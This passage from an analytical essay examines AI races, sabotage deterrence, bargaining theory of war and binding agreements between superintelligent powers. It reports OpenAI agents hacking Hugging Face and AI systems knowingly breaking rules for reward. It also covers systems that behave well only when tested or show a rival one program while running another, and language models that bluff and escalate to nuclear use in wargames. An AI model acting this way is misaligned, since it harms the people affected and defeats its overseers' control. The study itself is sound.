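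Companies can also pause alone or conditionally. A company that stops a training run after an accident, whatever its competitors do, has paused alone. If it instead promises to stop if its main competitors do, it gives up little if they refuse, and the offer may change their decision if they believe it. A pledge to pause unless a competitor is close behind is weaker than it sounds, because the exception applies when the race is close enough to be dangerous.

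### Would a bigger lead make the race safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race for the sake of safety, because a large lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend extra time on alignment. Both models partly support his argument. A leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution in the first model and can pause alone in the second.

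A lead is hard to get and keep. A country has to move fast to open a gap before it can slow down, and its rival has every reason to catch up. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals can steal the leader's research, they will keep pace, and if they can't, they may decide that their only option is to attack the project. In their view, a country could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide how close it was to superintelligence, or if its rivals thought they might win. But if rivals didn't understand the stakes, the main reason for racing would disappear, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Rivals would think they might win only if the race were close, which would leave no spare time for safety.

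They also argue that a state would find it hard to get both a decisive military advantage and a system it can control. If superintelligence arrived gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Anyone who expects such an advantage should therefore also expect a very rapid leap in capability, and control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before anyone could replace them. This seems right as an argument against people who expect a decisive advantage, but it has less force against a government that wants powerful AI for economic growth.

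Even a successful project could endanger its own country. A system that could overpower foreign armies would give its controllers the same advantage over everyone at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier. The haste and secrecy of a race would also leave voters and legislators with little say in how the system was built or whom it obeyed.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a leader who will use the lead to work on safety. The paper says the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Anyone who recommends building up a lead now has to trust whoever is in charge later to use it for safety.

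### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to stop the race that requires little trust between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* and a short version for Time, both from March 2025, they argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. If every state expects sabotage, none can hope to build it alone, so none should try. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

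The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. A state that has lost the race to superintelligence may have no way to strike back, so it has to sabotage the rival system before it is finished. MAIM therefore requires a state to notice a dangerous project in time, recognise that it has crossed a line and be able and willing to stop it. The builder also has to know in advance that its rival can and will do this. In Time, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for better surveillance of foreign AI programmes, stronger cyberattack capabilities and a clear warning about which projects would provoke a response.

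Each of these requirements lowers the chance that a rival can stop a project. Suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project in time, an 80 per cent chance of deciding to act and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if it does. It would stop the project only about half the time. If the builder valued success at 100, staying out at 20 and a sabotaged project at 0, it would go ahead as long as its chance of finishing was above 20 per cent. To deter it, the rival would need about a 93 per cent chance at each step. The rival may get several attempts, which improves its odds, but the builder can repair the damage and protect itself better the next time.

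Detecting a superintelligence project is the easiest part, at least for now. Katzke and Futerman expect one to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and to have supply chains and energy use that intelligence agencies can track. They concede that detection would be harder if developers could train such a system across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. Finding a data centre is also easier than knowing what is running inside it. The triple-risk paper says current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

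This makes it hard to choose a threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about a state that is close to building a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. But AI agents already do much of the engineering work on new AI systems, and the triple-risk paper suggests that this may be an early stage of the same process. If ordinary AI-assisted research counts, every leading developer has already passed the threshold. If the threshold is set much later, a fast takeoff could carry a project past it in weeks, before a government had agreed on what was happening.

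Escalation is the most serious problem. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and the triple-risk paper says it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It cites two critiques, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash and Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. It says it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough, but it doesn't rule out a strike. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman worry that having cyber and conventional weapons makes a state more likely to attack, because it might think it could keep the conflict limited.

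Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer doubts about whether states would act by arguing that states would have no better option. In Time they say that neither Xi nor Putin would stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and they expect MAIM to become the default whether or not anyone plans for it. This is plausible for the last weeks of an obvious intelligence explosion, but less so for the years before, when a rival sees only more data centres and somewhat better models. MAIM might therefore delay a project or cause a crisis without deterring anyone from starting. If it did work, it would keep the world multipolar by preventing any power from finishing first.

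Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest the more modest aim of preparing the United States to survive the transition whatever course it takes. They want it to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it down. It would still be useful if treaties and threats both failed, but it doesn't reduce the chance that somebody loses control of a superintelligent AI.

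### Are states and companies behaving as the models predict?

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent is the threshold at which the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each developer does best to hold back if its rivals do. Both men are still in the race, but that doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in a stag hunt also race when they don't trust each other. To tell the two games apart, we would need to see what a developer does when it is confident that its rivals have stopped.

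The triple-risk paper, from October 2026, doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by the country's public statements and behaviour. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Some of them probably believe it, while others may gain from exaggerating the threat. If the paper is right, the most urgent danger is that this mistaken belief could become true, because China may start racing if it thinks the United States already is.

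American policy has been inconsistent. In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was saying that the winner takes everything, and in the moratorium model states are least willing to pause under that assumption. But his government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world probably wouldn't let its only serious rival buy those chips.

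Beliefs about the danger could still change. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. But most of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024. The triple-risk paper describes a sharp change in the United States in early 2025, when a drive to shrink the federal workforce targeted most of the government's AI specialists, including those working on safety.

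Events may do more to change minds than declarations. The triple-risk paper cites the August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It treats the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. An incident like this should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the chance of losing control. In the August essay's model, no amount of trust could stop the race if that estimate were 5 per cent, but at 20 per cent each side would abandon the race if it thought the other had about an even chance of doing the same.

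Some safety measures don't depend on what rivals do. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The triple-risk paper recommends sharing alignment research in the same way. A country that gives its rival a better method of controlling AI also makes itself safer, because it would be affected by whatever the rival built.

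## Would superintelligent rivals go to war?

If the race ends with several superintelligent powers, they will have plenty to fight over, including territory, computing power and the resources of space. But fighting would destroy some of what they want, so whoever won, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result without a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon says the central puzzle about war is why two sides that know in advance that fighting is destructive still fail to reach a deal that avoids it.

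### The bargain that should exist

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in every period. Each values next period's prize at 0.9 times this period's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War would cost each side 1, and A would win everything with probability 0.6. A can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Any split that gives A between 5 and 7 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*. Its width, 2, is the combined cost of the war.

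The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling. A power that would rather toss a coin for everything than have half for certain might refuse every split. Fearon thinks few leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception, but an AI might not share the usual dislike of risk.

The range also depends on how large the costs of war are compared with the stakes. If the prize were worth 1,000 and war still cost each side 1, a peaceful split would have to give A between 599 and 601. Rivals disputing the cosmic commons could have almost no room for error in their negotiations for this reason.

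In deciding whether to go to war, powers weigh only the losses that matter to them. If those powers are AIs, human deaths might not affect the decision at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many AIs would be safer for humanity than one, except in a lasting conflict between AIs, where people could become civilian casualties.

### Why rational powers might still fight

Fearon finds three ways the bargain can fail. One is that nobody can divide the prize. He thinks this is the least convincing, because the sides can usually add money or concessions on something else. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Rulers often refuse to compromise because of domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no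 government could have persuaded its people to let the two princes take turns.

Superintelligent powers should be good at designing such trades, and AIs with no voters to satisfy would have fewer reasons to reject them. Supremacy is harder to share than territory such as a galaxy, because two powers can't both have the final say over each other.

Another cause is private information, combined with reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50 per cent chance. If "almost certain" meant 95 per cent, then with the numbers above Russia would have wanted at least 8.5 out of 10 and Japan at least 4, so no split could satisfy both. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but it couldn't correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about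 the quality of its forces, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

Greater intelligence would remove part of this problem. People with the same facts often make different forecasts because the world is complicated, so better reasoners should disagree less. Fearon suspected that limited reasoning may cause more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent concluded that it must be stronger than they had thought.

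Rivals would still have secrets, because a superintelligence would probably be better not only at spying but also at hiding things and bluffing. A power has an especially strong reason to hide its cyber weapons, because if it shows how it can break into a rival's network, the rival learns what to repair.

The third cause is that one side can't commit to keeping the deal. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next period and stay there. From then on, B could expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 from war, so A could demand the whole prize in every period and B would gain nothing by resisting. Before that happens, the most A can give B is all of this period's prize, which is worth 1. B therefore fights now, because it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from war and at most 1 from waiting.

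Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave B, say, 3.5 over the long run. A would willingly promise this, but it would have no reason to keep its word once it was stronger. Even if B understands A's motives perfectly and doesn't expect A to attack, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a major war partly because they feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to take risks but didn't cause the war by itself. Other problems, including bluffing, led the two sides to misjudge each other.

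*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, even superintelligent powers with good models of one another might be unable to predict which crisis would end in war.

### Why sudden growth is dangerous

In the example, the speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rises by only 0.05 per period, reaching 0.9 after six periods, A can always offer B enough to keep the peace. A has to give up three quarters of the prize in the first period, and this share falls gradually to half in the sixth, after which A can take everything. But if A's chance rises in a single jump and then stays constant, B will attack if the new chance is above about 0.68.

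A takeoff lasting decades would leave time for such payments, but one lasting weeks would look to other powers like A's jump. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that private information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Fear of a rival's future power also motivates threats to sabotage its project. The danger could continue after several superintelligences existed, because any of them might make a breakthrough the others couldn't match. Greater intelligence would reduce this danger only if it also provided better ways to make binding promises.

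The prospect of a very destructive war can deter even a declining power. If war would do more than 3 in damage to B in the example, B would do better to take this period's prize and give in afterwards. Nuclear weapons could raise the damage far above that, so a nuclear-armed state might accept a very bad peace.

A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to war. Computing power would likewise make whoever gained it stronger in the next dispute. But Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change each side's chance of winning. Chips can be handed over in small batches, but a trained model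 can't, since a rival either has a working copy or doesn't.

### Striking first

Fearon compares powers that gain from a surprise attack to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and can't punish it. The same would be true of AIs if one could permanently disable another in a single attack.

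Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. If the prize is still worth 10 and war still costs each side 1, A will attack unless peace gives it at least 6.5, and B will attack unless peace gives it at least 4.5. These add up to 11, which is more than the prize is worth, so no split can satisfy both. A peaceful split is possible only if A's chance of winning is at most 20 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when B does. If war cost each side 3 instead of 1, the limit would be 60 points.

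Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war by themselves, because the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks such advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by shrinking the bargaining range. Past peace would be weaker evidence of future peace among superintelligent powers, because one of them might suddenly acquire the ability to disarm its rivals.

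He also distinguishes this kind of advantage from two others. If new technology reduces an attacker's losses without making the attack more likely to succeed, the bargaining range shrinks but a bargain still exists. If it makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may become less attractive, because states care most about survival.

A power can also alarm its rivals without intending to attack them, because the steps one state takes to make itself safer can make another less safe. This is called the *security dilemma*. AI makes it worse because the same system can often both attack and defend. For example, a system that a government builds to find flaws in its own software can also find flaws in its neighbour's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up the development of offensive capabilities.

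Fearon objects that the security dilemma may explain arms races but not war, since two frightened states could still negotiate. He also finds it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. This may be too optimistic, since a state can't be sure that its rival would attack only out of fear, and a rival planning a surprise attack would offer the same assurances as one that wanted peace.

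### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Whether superintelligent rivals would go to war depends largely on the *offence-defence balance*, which is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance for a land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A higher ratio means the defender is safer. If an attacker needed to spend $3 billion to beat a defence that cost $1 billion, the ratio would be 3.

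*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. It argues that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, because governments should try to help defenders whether offense or defense is ahead. That is reasonable policy advice, but we still need some idea of which is ahead to predict whether rival powers would stay at peace.

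*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states do worst when neither attack nor defence is much easier, rather than when attack has the greatest advantage. If defence is much easier, a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. If attack is much easier, war is likely, but it tends to be short and do relatively little damage. In between, states have to spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that do happen are large. Among superintelligent rivals, however, even a short war with little damage could leave a single power in control of everyone.

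The balance between offense and defense can also shift as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, extra investment by the two sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A cyberattack works if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender hasn't found and repaired. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side can find one. There is a 90 per cent chance that they find different flaws, in which case the attacker gets in. If each side can find all ten, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw and that their searches are independent.

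| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attack succeeds, 10 flaws | Attack succeeds, 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 10% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

AI could make searches for flaws much more thorough, which might favour defence in the long run. But the table shows that with 100 flaws, a defender that finds 90 per cent of them is hardly safer than one that finds 10 per cent. AIs that are good at finding flaws but still far from perfect could therefore make the world more dangerous before they made it safer.

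Defenders also have to improve along with attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that lag behind in security. They benefit from some of the protection that companies such as Apple and Google build into their products, but many also run their own software, which they have to secure themselves. A superintelligent pole might defend its own data centres very well while the hospitals and power stations in its host country remained easy targets.

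*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its model compares how much one more unit of attacking AI raises a defender's insecurity with how much one more unit of defending AI lowers it. If the attacker's investment stays the same, the ratio of the first effect to the second rises as the defender invests more, because attacking AI both strengthens attacks and erodes existing AI defences. In the software example, the ratio falls because a more thorough defender leaves fewer flaws to find. Which model is closer to reality probably depends on whether attackers can learn to get around AI defences or have to rely on flaws that those defences missed.

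Some weapons may favour attack at any level of investment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to intercept nuclear missiles that never produced a reliable shield despite heavy spending. It says biological weapons are likely to favour attack too, because a cure takes longer to develop and distribute than a new pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that also finds that attackers have the advantage in biology, and says AI may increase it.

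As of 2026, nobody has established whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyber conflict. The *International AI Safety Report* says AI can shift the balance in unpredictable ways, and leaves open whether defensive AI brings a net benefit. The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents shows that AI systems can break into a real company, but we can't infer from one successful attack how many others would fail. Because open models lag behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, defenders with access to the closed models have some time to repair flaws before criminals can find them with open models. This helps against weak attackers, but not against a rival pole with its own leading model.

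### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have started to test how AI systems behave when they lead rival powers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

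Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell.

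Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and that 76 per cent of them reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The press release from King's College London, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95 per cent as the share in which models threatened nuclear strikes, which is a weaker claim. The models differed in how far they went:

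| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| strategic nuclear threats or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

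The models also bluffed. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down in only a quarter of cases.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of games. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Whether powers that run the same model stay at peace may therefore depend on the model.

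Payne cites two earlier experiments that also found aggression. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In another, by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

The rules of Payne's game probably explain some of the escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won. One side's gain was the other's loss, so there was little to bargain over. Conceding was close to a losing move, and a model that understood this would seldom do it. The instructions also encouraged boldness. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

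Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, as Payne acknowledges. He can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. The games had only two sides, so they can't show how alliances would work or what a third power would do. Payne says some work on larger tournaments and more varied crises is under way.

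Even with better rules, present models would be weak evidence about superintelligences. They learned from human writing, including a large literature on Cold War strategy, and may have been imitating the leaders in it. They also had nothing of their own to lose. A superintelligence might have different goals, see bargains that these models missed, or find ways to prove its intentions that no human leader has had. The same model could be passive in one scenario and ruthless in another, which is another reason not to predict a very different system's behaviour from either.

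The results are more relevant to governments that might soon ask systems like these for advice in a crisis. Real crises often have deadlines, and GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to anyone who tested it only in games without one.

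## Could they make agreements that bind?

In the example of a sudden power shift, A and B fight because B can't trust A to stay generous once A is stronger. Human states have no good way around this, since nobody can inspect a government to see what it will do in ten years. An AI's decisions come from code and numbers that another AI could, in principle, read before making a deal. If each side could see exactly how the other would decide, superintelligent powers might escape dilemmas that trap humans.

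### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's move. The prisoner's dilemma above could be played this way. Mutual restraint gives each power 3, mutual arming gives each 1, and a power that arms against a restrained rival gets 4 while the rival gets 0.

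Suppose both powers hand in a program that restrains if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise arms. The programs match, so both restrain and each power gets 3. If A hands in anything else, B's program finds a difference and arms, and A gets at most 1. Neither power can gain by switching programs, so mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, even though they play only once and nobody punishes cheats afterwards. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), programs that compare code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against opponents determined to hurt it.

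The weakness is that the two programs must be identical. An extra space in either one would make both arm, and rival laboratories would not write the same program by chance. Later versions check what the other program does, not how its code is written.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, because it never cooperates without proof. Against a copy of itself, this rule seems circular, since DupocBot cooperates only if it first proves that it will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic published in 1955, resolves this. Roughly, if a formal system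 can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. For two copies of DupocBot, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. So the proof exists, and they find it if their search covers long enough proofs.

Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, so each one cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and runs the simulation the rest of the time. The chain of simulations inside simulations then ends after 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies that choice. With the payoffs above, a power that armed against such a program would get 1.15 on average instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

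These are all short programs playing a simple game. Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in a negotiation, and Duclaux and colleagues say the theory needs much more work before it applies to real systems.

### Language models that write their own strategies

Language models can at least read and write short programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

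They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play each other by writing programs. Each program played ten rounds, after which both sides could read the other's last program and write a new one. A match consisted of ten such cycles, and the researchers ran ten matches for every pairing. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, in which each player has a colour and loses two points whenever the other player takes a coin of that colour.

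The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and other agents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to calculate which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents. In the coin game, the agents that cared only about their score took over completely.

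The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. The agents mostly adapted between rounds to what the other side had done, which is how people already cooperate without access to each other's minds. The study is therefore better evidence about repeated play than about binding agreements. The matches also used only one model, whose training data probably included a great deal about tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

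### Is the program you see the one that runs?

A power could show its rival one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this can undo everything transparency achieves. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game (leaving aside players who pick programs at random). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Testing the rival's system from outside deters cheating only if the system can't tell tests from real use, because otherwise it can behave well in tests and differently everywhere else.

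Partial transparency may be enough, however. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight programs, with the more successful ones becoming more common. Each program received a signal that removed some of its uncertainty about which program it was facing. It cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. With signals based on how programs behave, full cooperation became possible at these levels:

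| Confidence a program needs | Share of uncertainty the signal must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

With programs that needed 80 per cent confidence, nobody cooperated when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but every population ended up cooperating when it removed 48 per cent. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Still, the abrupt change suggests that a small improvement in inspection could matter a great deal if it crossed such a threshold.

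*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on LessWrong, lists ways of checking on each other that superhuman AIs could have and humans lack. They could inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), keep those weights in joint custody, or train a successor together. The essay admits that weights don't by themselves reveal how a model will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage a joint successor, and that any verification method needs verifying too. But it argues that the two sides only need enough verification to make a deal better than the alternative.

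The worse the alternative to a deal, the more risk of being cheated a side should accept. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 10, and A can expect 5 from war and B 3. Suppose a deal would give A 6 and B 4, and a side that is cheated gets nothing. A should accept if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 17 per cent, and B if it thinks the chance is below 25 per cent. If each side lost 3 from fighting instead of 1, those limits would rise to 50 and 75 per cent.

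### Enforcers, delegates and mergers

Rivals that don't trust each other might trust an AI they built together to enforce their agreements. Bostrom considers such treaty enforcers in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Two powers might agree to limit their computing power, for example, and give the enforcer the means to shut down any data centre over the limit. Each would need to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a back door in it, and it would have to be strong enough to stop either of them. If it could stop them on every important question, the world would have a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though one with a narrow job and no other goals.

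Smaller deals might need AI enforcement too. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that courts in common-law countries typically won't enforce contracts over future income. People who wanted to trade shares of their post-AGI wealth might therefore have to rely on AIs to arbitrate and enforce the deal.

AI delegates could help when rivals have secrets to protect, because they could share those secrets with each other and then forget them. In 1904, Japan couldn't prove its strength to Russia without giving away its war plan. If each side could have sent an AI that knew its secrets into a sealed computer, the two AIs could have compared plans, agreed terms and deleted everything except the terms. Some information would still have leaked, because the Russians would have inferred from unexpectedly good terms for Japan that it was stronger than they thought.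 Each side would also have needed to know that the other's delegate was telling the truth.

The most complete solution is for the rivals to merge into one agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. The merged agent might give A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, roughly in line with their chances of winning a war. Since A and B would no longer exist separately, a later shift in power could not tempt either of them to break the deal.

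Rivals that merge have to choose the weights on their goals carefully. Suppose the merged agent has 10 units of a resource, gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and each goal gains one point for every unit devoted to it. The agent would spend all ten units on A's goal, even if B had expected 40 per cent of the resource. If each goal's score were instead the square root of the units devoted to it, the agent would devote 6.9 units to A's goal and 3.1 to B's. Rivals whose goals don't have diminishing returns would therefore do better to fix the shares directly, or draw lots. Rivals would also have a reason to lie about their goals before the merger, so a merger needs inspection as much as a treaty does.

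States can't merge their goals in this way, although AIs acting for them might. If every power joined, the merger would also end the multipolar world, replacing it with a singleton formed without conquest.

All of these deals are easier to make while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the powers make no early agreements. By the time one of them pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate, and the losers get nothing.

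### Which agreement?

Two powers that can make binding agreements still have to settle on which one to make. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria with their eight programs and full transparency. In one, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they choose programs at random, both cooperate 61 per cent of the time and get 1.5 each on average. In the third, both always defect and get nothing. The simulated populations all reached full cooperation, which is encouraging, but this is an easy case because both players prefer the same outcome.

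Binding agreements are harder to make when each power prefers a different one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different formulas for fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Mathematicians have given good arguments for both.

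The formulas can give very different results. Suppose B can gain 10 as long as A gains no more than 5, and each further point A gains reduces B's gain by two, up to a maximum of 10 for A, where B gets nothing. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each 6.7. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each sees the other's demand as bullying. In Kokotajlo's story, the two AIs meet many years after making their resolutions and end up locked into all-out war.

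### Threats and commitment races

Agents that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Suppose A threatens to do 5 in damage to B unless B hands over 3, and A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. If A can't bind itself, B can refuse, because going ahead would only leave A worse off. If A can bind itself, B does better to hand over the 3. Because the agent that commits first has the advantage, B's best protection is to bind itself never to give in, and to make sure A knows this before A makes the threat.

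Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race* and illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs might look like this:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

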